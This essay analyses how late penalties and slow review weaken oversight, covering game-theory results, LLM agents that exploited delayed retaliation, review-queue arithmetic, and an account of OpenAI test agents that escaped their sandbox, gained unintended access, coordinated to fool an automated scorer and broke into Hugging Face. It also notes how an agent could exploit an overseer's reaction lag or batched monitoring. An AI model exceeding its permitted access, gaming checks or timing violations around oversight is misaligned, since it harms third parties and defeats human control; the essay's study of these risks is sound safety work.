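The players in *Time-dependent effects hinder cooperation on the public goods game* have no discount factor. They sit on a square grid, where each group consists of a player and its four neighbours, so each player belongs to five overlapping groups. A player can contribute, defect, or contribute and also punish defectors. Players tend to copy neighbours who earned more. In each time step, every player gets on average one chance to change strategy.

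Punishment comes in two forms. Under pool punishment, a defector pays one fine of 0.125 in each group that contains at least one punisher. Under peer punishment, it pays that fine to every punisher in the group. Punishing costs a tenth of the fine, and the defector pays the fine τ steps later.

With a delay of τ = 5 and pool punishment, the punishers died out at almost every value of the factor that multiplies the common pool. Ordinary cooperators appeared at lower factors than without a delay, but defectors were more common. The paper reports that punishment becomes less effective as the delay grows, under peer punishment as well. However, it plots results only for τ = 5 under pool punishment, which show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

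Late punishment matters here because players copy whoever is doing well now. A new defector looks successful for five steps before its first fine. A player that has gone back to contributing may still be fined for earlier defections, which would make contributing look worse than it is.

The fines were also weak from the start. At a factor of 3.6, where punishers and defectors are about equally common without a delay, a contribution of 1 returns 0.72 to the player who makes it. Defecting saves the remaining 0.28 in each group, more than twice the pool fine. Contributors survive mainly because they cluster and benefit from one another. The simulation shows how delay affects a fine that barely works, and a heavier fine might still work under the same delay.

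People have coped better with a similar delay. In *When punishment strikes late*, Waichman and Stenzel (2019) had people play a game in which punishment took effect five periods after another player imposed it. Peer punishment was still very effective at supporting cooperation, but it was efficient only when players could clearly link the punishment to their past contributions. Unlike people, the simulated players have no way to use information about what an old penalty was for.

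*Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues, 2020) tested late sanctions from an authority rather than from other players. The 296 participants guessed which card a computer had drawn, and on four occasions they could cheat by looking first. Cheating raised the expected payoff for the round from about 4.2 to 10 before any penalty, and it took money from a charity. Cheaters had a 25% chance of being caught, fined 10 and suspended for a round. The researchers delayed the verdict, the penalty, or both.

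| Verdict | Penalty after the verdict | Share of opportunities in which people cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Immediate | 38.2% |
| Immediate | Two rounds later | 53.2% |
| Two rounds later | Immediate | 50.4% |
| Two rounds later | Two rounds later | 37.5% |

The first two rows fit the incentive view, since cheating rose when only the penalty was late. The last row doesn't, because the longest delay deterred people as effectively as no delay. Buckenmaier and colleagues suggest that waiting for an uncertain verdict creates dread, but they acknowledge that the full pattern fits neither ordinary discounting nor existing theories of anticipation. Everyone received their money at the end of the session, so ordinary discounting should have had little effect in any of the four conditions.

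### How reaction time affects cooperation between people

*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) provides the clearest evidence that slow responses reduce cooperation. Pairs of students played 60-second games of the prisoner's dilemma that differed in how quickly a player could react. In the continuous version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw the other player's choice almost immediately. In another version, they could switch only eight times, at intervals of 7.5 seconds. In the one-shot version, each player made a single choice and learned the other's only at the end.

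The median pair cooperated 89% of the time in the continuous version, 25% with eight intervals and 0% in the one-shot version. In continuous play, the median player took 0.62 seconds to respond to a defection. Payoffs made little difference in continuous play but a large difference with eight intervals, where median cooperation ranged from 75% with the most favourable payoffs to zero with the least favourable.

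Friedman and Oprea then ran sessions with 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 intervals and one set of payoffs: 10 points for mutual cooperation, 18 for defecting against a cooperator, 4 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Cooperation never became established with two or four intervals, when players had to wait at least 15 seconds to respond. It rose almost linearly as the wait shortened, and with one-second intervals it nearly reached the level in the continuous version.

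The standard argument about a known last round would predict constant defection in all these games. Friedman and Oprea's explanation is that people settle for a strategy that is nearly the best. If a player cooperates until the other defects and then retaliates after a lag τ, measured as a fraction of the game, it falls short of the best possible reply by at most

(x + y − 10)τ

where x is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and y the payoff for mutual defection. With the payoffs above, the shortfall is at most 0.12 points out of about 10 when the lag is 1% of the game, and 1.5 points when it is an eighth. With some further assumptions about when players stop cooperating, the predicted median share of time spent in cooperation is

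1 − √2 · x/(10 − y) · τ

This gives about 93% for a one-second wait, 72% for four seconds, 47% for 7.5 seconds and none beyond about 14 seconds. The results followed these predictions closely.

One player also profited from a reaction lag much shorter than a second. This player switched to defection and back many times before the other could respond, gaining a fraction of a penny each time, until the other player defected too. An agent that learned how long its overseer takes to react could do the same.

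The experiment isn't a direct test of slow oversight, though, because longer intervals slowed both players. This also made it riskier to cooperate first and harder to repair cooperation after a defection. In the continuous version, a player who defected before the last ten seconds went back to cooperating 82% of the time. An overseer that is slow to punish doesn't stop agents from returning to the rule quickly, so some of the drop in cooperation that Friedman and Oprea measured may not apply to slow oversight.

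### Language models with a delayed opponent

*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) adapted this game for language models. Two agents, running on either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, played for 60 seconds through a shared server. The payoffs were again 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Each agent chose every second, but its choice reached the server only after a fixed delay of up to 20 seconds. The payoffs then changed, and the opponent saw the new choice.

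Every second, the agent received its current score and a record of the past 15 seconds. It then had to describe the opponent's character, predict the results of cooperating and defecting, and choose between them. The prompt mentioned the delay but did not suggest exploiting it, and the only goal it gave the agent was to maximise its own reward. The researchers ran ten games for each delay and measured behaviour over the last 20 seconds of each game.

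For both models, mutual cooperation was highest without a delay, fell substantially at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Mutual defection hardly changed. Most of the difference came from exploitation, where one agent defected while the other cooperated, which rose and then fell as the delay grew. In one game with a five-second delay, an agent mistook its opponent's late response for tolerance. It wrote, "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience", and went on to defect.

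Nishimoto and colleagues explain the U shape with two opposing effects. A longer delay makes defection more tempting, because retaliation comes later. But these agents mostly played something close to tit-for-tat, so one defection tended to set off a chain of exploitation and counter-exploitation. When the delay is very long, each retaliation takes longer, and fewer follow.

To test this explanation, they built a simple model that doesn't use a language model. With probability p, an agent copies its opponent's last visible move. Otherwise, it defects with a probability of α times the delay. With p at 0.8 or 0.9 and α at 0.1 or 0.2, the model largely reproduced the U shape over 500 runs per point. The probability of defecting, which represents temptation, can't exceed one. If the delay is in seconds, temptation therefore stops rising at 10 seconds when α is 0.1 and at 5 seconds when α is 0.2.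 The recovery at longer delays comes from slower retaliation, which rising temptation no longer offsets.

The short games may also account for some of the recovery among the language models. With a 20-second delay, a defection chosen at second 10 takes effect at second 30, and even an instant reply takes effect only at second 50. If an agent chooses to defect after second 20, the game ends before any retaliation can arrive. Long chains of retaliation had no time to form, but they might in a longer game. The record also covers only 15 seconds, so by the time retaliation arrives, the defection that caused it is no longer in the record, and the agent may see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

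The study also had a small sample of ten games per delay, and both agents always had the same personality, which was highly agreeable, neurotic and not conscientious. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the agents' tendency to return to cooperation after a defection to high agreeableness, so other personalities might not produce a U shape. The agents were also peers who could exploit each other. An overseer usually has nothing to gain from counter-exploitation, so a long delay would have no chain of exploitation to break up. The fall in cooperation at moderate delays is therefore more likely to carry over to oversight than the recovery at long delays.

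### Whether language models weigh future penalties

The deterrence condition represents an agent's patience as a number, but language models may not have a consistent level of patience. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the chance that a repeated prisoner's dilemma would end after each round. A higher chance has the same effect as a lower discount factor, so it should produce more defection. Google's Gemini models defected more as the chance rose, and at 75% they always defected. OpenAI's models became more forgiving as the chance rose, and at 75% they always cooperated. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, cooperation in repeated games did not depend on the probability of another round.

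Some agents may not respond even to quick penalties. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and went on committing crimes. In half of the cases where a sanctioned agent offended again, it did so within one hour of game time. The paper suggests that a sanction may change nothing if it leaves the agent's prompt as it was, in which case punishing an agent like Anchor faster would not help.

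These results weaken the formula more than the mechanism. The agents in Nishimoto and colleagues' games did take advantage of slow retaliation, and their prompts contained evidence that it was slow. A delay may matter most for agents that can see from their own records that nothing happened the last time they broke a rule. A later section discusses what agents learn from consequences that arrive late.

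### Steady defection instead of a cycle

In Itkin's oscillation model, rule-breaking limits itself because more violations eventually bring more punishment. This limit is absent when the deterrence condition fails. Breaking the rule is then advantageous in every round while the lag stays the same, so the population can settle into constant defection. The public goods simulation fits this description, since at τ = 5 defectors became more common but their numbers showed no regular cycle. The researchers had expected a cycle and looked specifically for one that matched the delay.

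The move to defection may also be sudden. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, simulated players that each keep a table of how well cooperating and defecting have worked in different situations. Cooperators sometimes gave up some of their own payoff to punish defecting neighbours, and the punishment was immediate. About 47% of players cooperated without punishment. When punishers had to give up a lot, a penalty of 0.62 left almost nobody cooperating, while one of 0.63 led to a high level of cooperation. A penalty that was slightly too weak was thus worse than none, because players learned to avoid the loss from punishing by not cooperating. Near such thresholds, the same settings could lead to either outcome, depending on the population's history.

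If lateness works like a smaller penalty, a slightly longer review queue could shift a population of this kind from cooperation to defection, and clearing the queue might not restore cooperation. Zhao and colleagues did not simulate delays, so this is an extrapolation. Strategies designed for delayed responses can also sustain cooperation where a simple threat of retaliation fails.

The two mechanisms call for different responses from an operator. In Itkin's example, doubling the punishment shortened the delay the population could tolerate, whereas under the deterrence condition a larger penalty lengthens it. The violation record can help an operator tell which problem it has, but only if someone knows what violation rate to expect, because a fleet whose agents always gain by breaking rules can have a constant rate.

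## The view that delay can be harmless or helpful

The deterrence condition limits how late a punishment can come, but patient agents can be deterred even by punishments that come quite late. Patience can also make deterrence work when observations arrive at unpredictable times or not at all. When observations are noisy, a delayed response can support more cooperation than an immediate one. Some of the loops discussed earlier are stable at any delay because of their structure. The results below concern what players, overseers and learning algorithms can do when the structure does not guarantee stability.

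### Waiting until the record is complete

Suppose a group of agents plays a cooperation game every day, and news of each day's play reaches different agents at different times, up to six days later. If agents retaliate as soon as they hear of a defection, some will retaliate before others know why. An agent that hears of the retaliation before the original defection may mistake it for a new one and retaliate in turn.

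Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, avoid this problem by having everyone wait. In the example, the agents treat each weekday as a separate game, or "thread". What they do on a Monday depends only on what happened on earlier Mondays, which every agent has fully observed by then. In general, if every observation arrives within K rounds, K + 1 threads are enough. Each thread effectively has no lag, so any strategy that sustains cooperation without a lag can also sustain it within a thread, including forgiving strategies and those designed for noisy observations.

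The drawback is that K + 1 rounds pass between consecutive moves in a thread, so an agent with discount factor d behaves within the thread as if its discount factor were d^(K+1). With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, permanent retaliation works if d^(K+1) is at least 0.5. This is the same deterrence condition as in the previous section, so threads don't make impatient agents easier to deter. They do keep agents' responses coordinated when news arrives irregularly.

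If there is no upper limit on the lag, the players wait until an observation has very probably arrived and ignore it if it comes later. Fudenberg and colleagues prove a version of the folk theorem, a classic result about repeated games, for two players who observe each other almost perfectly. Roughly, players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the other could limit them to. The chance that an observation never arrives must be small, because a player has little reason to cooperate if their partner probably won't find out what they did.

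For larger groups, their result requires communication. The agents receive the same noisy signal at different times and tell each other what they have seen, using messages that travel much faster than the signals. If the reports conflict, or if nobody has seen anything, the agents permanently stop cooperating in that thread. This threat gives agents a reason to report honestly, as long as an agent that has seen nothing can be fairly sure that another has seen the signal. Fudenberg and colleagues don't know whether their two-player result extends to larger groups without communication.

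Several assumptions make the theorem hard to apply to a fleet of AI agents:

- **Every observation has a timestamp.** The players know which round each piece of news is about. The overseer in Itkin's oscillation model sees only one alarm figure for the whole population, so the theorem doesn't show that the cycles in that model would disappear.
- **Each round starts afresh.** Monday's game can be independent of Tuesday's only if nothing carries over except what the players remember. In a codebase, a test that an agent weakens on Monday is still weak on Tuesday.
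- **The lag stays the same as patience grows.** An operator could bring the discount factor per action closer to 1 by making agents act more often, but a one-day review would then last more actions.

Waiting can also help when something does carry over. In the round-by-round example with a lag of five and a gain of 0.5, the overseer kept correcting an error it had already fixed, and the swings grew. If it corrects only every sixth round, each correction uses a figure that already reflects the previous correction. The error falls to 0.5 in round 1, 0.25 in round 7 and 0.125 in round 13. This is stable, though much slower than correcting with no lag.

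The biggest objection is that agents won't necessarily reach an equilibrium just because it exists. The theorem shows that no player gains by deviating if the others follow these strategies. But constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the proof doesn't show how learning agents would move from defection to the cooperative equilibrium. Nishimoto and colleagues similarly criticize the work for showing only that cooperation is theoretically possible. Cooperation partly recovers at long delays in their own games, but they attribute this to slower retaliation rather than deliberate waiting, so it doesn't answer the objection. An overseer might have an easier task than a group of equals because it can announce a fixed waiting period and keep to it, so only the agents have to adapt.

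### Judging noisy observations in batches

Delay can be useful when the overseer sometimes mistakes an innocent act for a violation. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce showed in 1991 that players can sustain more cooperation if noisy signals reach them in batches than if each signal arrives immediately.

A simplified case without discounting shows why. An agent that cooperates produces a bad signal with probability 0.1, and an agent that cheats gains 1 and produces a bad signal with probability 0.5. An overseer that judges every round separately has to make the punishment P large enough that

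(0.5 − 0.1) × P ≥ 1

so P is at least 2.5. The overseer will also punish a cooperating agent in one round out of ten, which costs that agent an average of 0.25 per round. This is the price of deterrence even if nobody ever cheats.

Now suppose the overseer looks at two rounds together and punishes only if both signals are bad. For an agent that always cooperates, the chance of this is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Cheating once raises it to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The punishment must therefore be at least 1/0.04 = 25, but the cooperating agent's expected loss over the two rounds is still 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. If the overseer looks at three rounds together, the expected loss over all three is also 0.25.

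| When the overseer punishes | Punishment needed | Average rounds between wrongful punishments | Expected loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bad signal | 2.5 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Two bad signals out of two | 25 | 200 | 0.125 |
| Three bad signals out of three | 250 | 3,000 | 0.083 |
| At least two out of three | 13.9 | 107 | 0.130 |
| At least four out of ten | 56 | 780 | 0.072 |

A punishment of 250 may be more than the overseer can impose, but a less extreme rule can avoid much of this problem, as the last two rows show. Punishing four bad signals out of ten requires less than a quarter of the punishment for three out of three, and it also wastes less. However, the overseer has to wait ten rounds, and because of discounting, a delayed punishment deters less. The punishment comes nine rounds after the first act in the batch, so for an agent with d = 0.9 it would have to be about 2.6 times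 as large to deter cheating in the first round.

Batching also works only if the agent doesn't see the signals as they come in. Under the three-out-of-three rule, a cooperating agent's first signal is good 90% of the time. If the agent sees that good signal, it knows that the overseer can't punish it for that batch, so it can safely cheat in the other two rounds. The agent's access to the signals therefore has to be delayed along with the overseer's response. This may be hard to arrange for coding agents, which can often run the same automated checks as their reviewers.

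The calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent. If a reviewing model consistently misreads one agent's coding style, all the signals in a batch could be bad at once. In the extreme case where false alarms always come in threes, an innocent agent facing a punishment of 250 would lose an average of 8.3 per round instead of 0.083. An operator should therefore check whether a reviewer's errors are correlated before combining its reports.

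Batching can prevent wrongful punishments only if cooperation sometimes produces a bad signal. This fits the result in Bhaskar and Obara's *Dynamic Games with Information Lag* (2010) that a lag often improves efficiency when monitoring is imperfect but never does when it is perfect. This work has limited direct application to fleets, though. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a 2011 paper by Bhaskar and Obara in which one long-lived player faces a series of short-lived opponents and lags last at most one round.

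More recent work suggests that the benefit is modest for patient players. *Nonrecursive Dynamic Incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) finds that withholding feedback can help at a given level of patience, but that as patience grows, the remaining inefficiency shrinks at a rate of the same order whether or not feedback is withheld. This result applies when the signals can, roughly, tell one player's deviation from another's. The overseer may then have a less wasteful option than batching. If it can fine the suspect and give the fine to the other agents, a wrongful fine costs the group nothing overall. Every punishment in the table is a pure loss, which is more like suspending an agent whose work the company needs.

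### Learning from rewards that arrive late

In the results above, players already know which strategies to follow. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Delays* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that agents can use to find a particular kind of equilibrium for themselves, even when their rewards arrive late.

The agents play many episodes of the same game, each with a fixed number of steps. At each step, every agent sees the current state of the game and picks an action, and the actions together determine the rewards and the next state. The reward for a visit to a state may arrive many episodes later, and two agents may wait different lengths of time for their rewards from the same visit.

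V-learning is an existing method in which each agent estimates how much reward it can still expect from each state and shifts towards actions that do well, without tracking what every other agent might do. When rewards arrive late, one agent may be learning from visit 4 to a state while another is still waiting for the reward from visit 3. The delay-adaptive version therefore uses a reward only when the rewards from all earlier visits to that state, at the same step of the game, have arrived. If an agent has received rewards for visits 1, 2 and 4, it learns from the first two and stores the reward for visit 4 until the one for visit 3 arrives. Every agent then learns from the visits in the same order, although not necessarily at the same time.

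The algorithm approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint plan, possibly using shared random draws, from which no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the plan and follow a policy of its own. The error is the most that any agent could gain by doing so. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is at most

H³ × √S × (√D + √A) / √K

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, D the longest delay in episodes, A the largest number of actions available to any one agent, and K now stands for the number of episodes. For any finite delay, the error bound goes to zero as the agents play more episodes. To reach a given small error, the number of episodes that the guarantee requires grows in proportion to D + A. If each agent has ten actions, a delay of ten episodes roughly doubles this number and a delay of 90 makes it about ten times as large. The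 guarantee also takes effect only after a number of episodes that grows with the square of the delay.

A reward that never arrives would block all later visits to the same state, so Zhang and colleagues add a rule that skips a missing reward once it has held up too much learning. In *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints* (2026), agents request rewards through communication instead of adapting to whatever delays occur.

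Delay does little damage here partly because the agents value a reward equally however late it arrives, so they don't face the temptation described in the previous section. The algorithm also credits each reward to the action that earned it, whereas the simulated players in the public goods game copied whoever was doing well at the moment. The result therefore applies to late penalties when there is a clear record of what each penalty was for, but not to an overseer that bases current punishments on an old average.

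Agents can also reach an equilibrium without cooperating. If each episode is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, and the algorithm would lead the agents there with or without a delay. An operator would still have to design rewards and sanctions that make following the rules an equilibrium.

The guarantee also doesn't cover what the agents are doing at the end of training. To carry out the equilibrium plan, they use shared random draws to pick policies from different points in their training. This mixture can be close to an equilibrium even if the agents' actual behaviour is still cycling. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a simpler algorithm that uses each reward on arrival would converge. Their algorithm did better in simulations, but these had only three agents, three states and two actions per agent.

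Guarantees for fixed-length episodes may not carry over to agents that run indefinitely. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) study games with no last step, in which agents discount future rewards. Assuming a conjecture about computational complexity, they prove that no efficient algorithm can find accurate coarse correlated equilibria in all such games when the agents learn independently, even if rewards aren't delayed.

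### Predicting ahead to cancel a delay

Other algorithms can make the agents' actual play settle down, at least in games where one player's gain is another's loss. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, use matching pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. An overseer choosing which of two files to inspect and an agent choosing which one to cut corners on face much the same problem.

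At equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Under many standard learning methods, their strategies circle this point instead of reaching it, although each player may still choose heads half the time on average. "Optimistic" methods stop the circling by using the last reward as an estimate of the next, which lets each player anticipate the other's next move. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that even with these methods, a delay of a single round makes the strategies move away from equilibrium.

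Their solution is to predict further ahead. With a delay of m rounds, a player is missing the last m rewards as well as the next one, so it adds m + 1 extra copies of the latest reward it has seen. If it adds n copies, the distance from equilibrium changes each round by a factor of approximately

exp[(m − n + ½) × (2η)²]

where η is the learning rate, or how strongly the player responds to rewards. Delay pushes the players outwards and prediction pulls them back. With η = 0.01 and no delay, one extra copy halves the distance about every 3,500 rounds. If the delay is ten rounds and the player still adds only one copy, the distance doubles about every 180 rounds. With 11 copies, it again halves about every 3,500 rounds. The formula leaves out the limits on real probabilities, but in simulations that included those limits, the players also converged only when n was greater than m.

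The proofs still require players to learn more slowly as the delay grows. For a delay of ten rounds, one of the guarantees needs a learning rate 66 times smaller than without a delay. In one simulation with a delay of 30 rounds, 35 copies were not enough, because the learning rate was too high for such a long delay. *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* (Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu, 2026) works out how long convergence takes in a related class of games without limits on the strategies. Doubling a long delay multiplies the guaranteed convergence time by about 32 if players predict just far enough to cover the next round, and by slightly more than four if they predict further.

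These guarantees assume that the delay is constant and known, that every player uses the algorithm, and that each player learns what each of its possible actions would have earned. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that the theory can cover some random delays if players always use rewards old enough to have arrived, which is the same kind of waiting that the delayed-response strategies use. Language-model agents don't update their behaviour with these formulas, and developers can't assume that the agents will predict ahead in the right proportion.

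The theory also treats each observed reward as exact, but adding 11 copies of a reward multiplies any error in it by 11. Batching, by contrast, protects innocent agents by making each observation matter less. An overseer whose information is both late and noisy may therefore have to choose between predicting ahead and waiting for more evidence.

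## The view that the main danger is what agents do before review arrives

In a repeated game, a late response to defection can still sustain cooperation because players lose only a few points to each defection and usually have another round. A deployed agent can delete a database or publish a password in a single step, and punishing it later doesn't undo the damage. On this view, an operator should first ask how much its agents can do before anyone stops them, which matters more than whether the oversight loop would eventually oscillate.

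The argument doesn't depend on how agents learn, so it applies even to agents that late sanctions can't deter, such as fixed agents and many that exist for only one task.

### Exposure

A simple estimate of exposure, counted as the actions between a violation and the moment someone stops it, is

exposure = actions per agent per minute × number of agents × delay in minutes

If 200 agents each take one action a minute and review is delayed by 12 minutes, they take 200 × 12 = 2,400 actions before review arrives.

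This figure counts every action the fleet takes during the delay, and most of those actions may be harmless. It is the right figure when a problem affects every agent, such as a bad instruction in a coding fleet's shared guide. If one agent breaks a rule and no other agent builds on its work, the exposure is only 12 actions. If 1% of all actions break the rule, the fleet commits 24 violations before the response takes effect.

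Exposure grows from the first minute of delay, whereas oscillation persists only above a critical delay, which was about nine and a half days in the earlier illustration of Itkin's model. The 200 agents here would take about 2.7 million actions in that time, so a fleet can be stable in Itkin's sense and still do a great deal of damage. The two approaches are compatible because total harm depends on both how often violations start and how much harm each one does before it ends. Sanctions mostly affect how often violations start, and exposure measures how much harm each one can do.

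The formula assumes that the number of misbehaving agents stays constant during the delay. Suppose instead that one agent finds a shortcut and the agents tell one another about it, so that the number using it doubles every two minutes. They take about 180 actions with it in 12 minutes but only about 20 in six, so halving the delay cuts the exposure by a factor of nine. But if the first action does all the harm, halving the delay may achieve very little.

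### Why the delay grows with the fleet

An operator can't treat the delay as fixed, because a larger fleet also sends more cases to the reviewers. In a simple queue, the average time between the arrival of a case and the end of its review is

1/(capacity − arrivals)

where both figures are in cases per hour. A team that can review 100 cases an hour takes an average of 3 minutes if 80 arrive each hour, 12 minutes if 95 arrive and 60 minutes if 99 arrive.

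Only spare capacity can clear a backlog. Over a long period, the number of open cases rises from *n* to *n* + 1 as often as it falls back. With 95 arrivals an hour and capacity for 100, *n* + 1 open cases are therefore 0.95 times as likely as *n*, which gives an average of 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19 open cases. Since 95 cases enter and leave each hour, each one stays open for an average of 19/95 of an hour, or 12 minutes.

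Suppose each agent in the example now sends the reviewers 0.475 cases an hour, so 200 agents send 95. The team can still review 100 an hour.

| Agents | Cases per hour | Average time to a finished review | Fleet's actions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 | 79.8 | 3 minutes | 500 |
| 200 | 95 | 12 minutes | 2,400 |
| 208 | 98.8 | 50 minutes | 10,400 |
| 210 | 99.75 | 4 hours | 50,400 |

Increasing the fleet by 4%, from 200 to 208 agents, more than quadruples the exposure. With 211 agents, cases arrive faster than the team can review them, so the backlog grows for as long as the fleet runs.

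The queue formula assumes that cases arrive randomly and independently, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It treats the team as one very fast reviewer who handles one case at a time, and assumes that no case leaves the queue without a review.

Changing these assumptions alters the numbers more than the pattern. With ten reviewers who each need six minutes per case, the average times at 80, 95 and 99 cases an hour are about 7, 16 and 64 minutes. If every review took the same time, the waits would be about half as long as in the simple queue. Bursts of cases make the waits longer, and agents that share a flaw are likely to produce bursts because they can all set off alarms at once.

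The results are also long-run averages. At 99 cases an hour, a queue that starts empty would take days to reach its average length, so a busy afternoon does less harm than the formula implies. Even when cases take 12 minutes on average, one in 20 takes more than 36. Reviewers under pressure may also check less carefully, which would keep the queue short without reducing the exposure.

### How fast agents' output is growing

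Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The company's chart, as described by Willison (2026) in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. The 30,000 figure may therefore be closer to a one-day high than to a typical day, but even 17,000 is nearly seven times the May figure.

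At five minutes per change, human review of the May volume would take 26 reviewers working eight hours a day, and the early September volume would take about 177. However, Anthropic names source control, builds and automated testing as its bottlenecks, not human review. A long queue for human approval of every change therefore seems unlikely, but this doesn't show how many changes people examine closely.

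*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that an agent working through Slack lands 65% of the product engineering pull requests of Anthropic's Claude Code team. At Salesforce, merged pull requests per developer rose 88.1% in the year to July. If the number of changes needing review grew as quickly, a team able to review 100 cases an hour would go from using half of that capacity to using 94%. In the simple queue, the average time to a finished review would rise from 1.2 minutes to about ten.

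These companies' figures measure the growing output that reviewers may have to check, but not how long each change waits. The median security-related agent change on GitHub spent 3.92 hours in review. At its early September rate, Anthropic would merge about 2,800 changes in that time, although conditions at Anthropic and on GitHub may be very different.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Each was supposed to work alone, without open internet access. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models'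 full abilities.

The table follows the timeline that OpenAI gives in its technical report. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent used a shared internal service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Agents gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended | Around this time, an internal team noticed the messages and the internet access |
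| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the shared service | After an alert, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity made the service crash | Responders discovered the administrator access, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
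| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | An alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and blocked new runs |

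The length of the delay depends on which event it is measured from. Responders began stopping the runs 68 days after the first note, 22 days after the June alert, more than eight days after agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face, and five hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July.

Most of the delay came from failing to recognise a serious problem and decide to stop it, rather than from a review queue, so hiring more reviewers might not have shortened it much. People saw the behaviour in May and again in June, but judged that the run could continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the message board even after the crash in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

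### How agents built on one another's work

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what agents did before review arrived. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They examined a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

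Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this board. That is nearly 600 an hour, which would keep about ten people busy around the clock if each item took a minute to read. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents began cooperating almost immediately, and three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents had a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they spent the following days looking for ways to fool it.

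Agents also handed on unfinished work. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and much more budget left. The founder sent it a file of findings and projects so that it could take over the research. The newcomer gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often delegated parts of them. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the newcomer. Other agents with little budget left ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but might produce useful information for the rest.

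The attack on Hugging Face spread in the same way. At 04:38 on 11 July, a Hugging Face server returned internal data to an agent, and by 05:04 credentials for the company's production systems were on the message board. The share of the board's agents that took part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. OpenAI reports that the agents gained administrator-level access across several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after first running code on one Hugging Face machine.

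Multiplying a fixed number of agents by the delay would understate this kind of exposure, because more agents joined over time and each could build on what the others had found. Stopping one agent would not have removed its discoveries from the board. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to OpenAI's shared service.

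OpenAI's reviewers don't appear to have ended the Hugging Face attack. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. METR thinks an external process probably killed them, but doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and found that these agents often made mistakes, so the counts and percentages are estimates. Because the investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, the dates on which OpenAI noticed and stopped the behaviour come from the company's own account.

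### Did slow review cause the behaviour?

Neither account establishes that it did. OpenAI points to a combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages that drew agents away from their original goal. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they could work. When agents considered hiding what they had done, the reasoning METR saw was always about fooling the automated scorer and never about human reviewers, so there is little sign that the agents were counting on people to be slow.

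Late review more plausibly affected how far the behaviour went. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. An earlier alert would have helped only if the team had then stopped the agents, which it didn't do after the alert in June.

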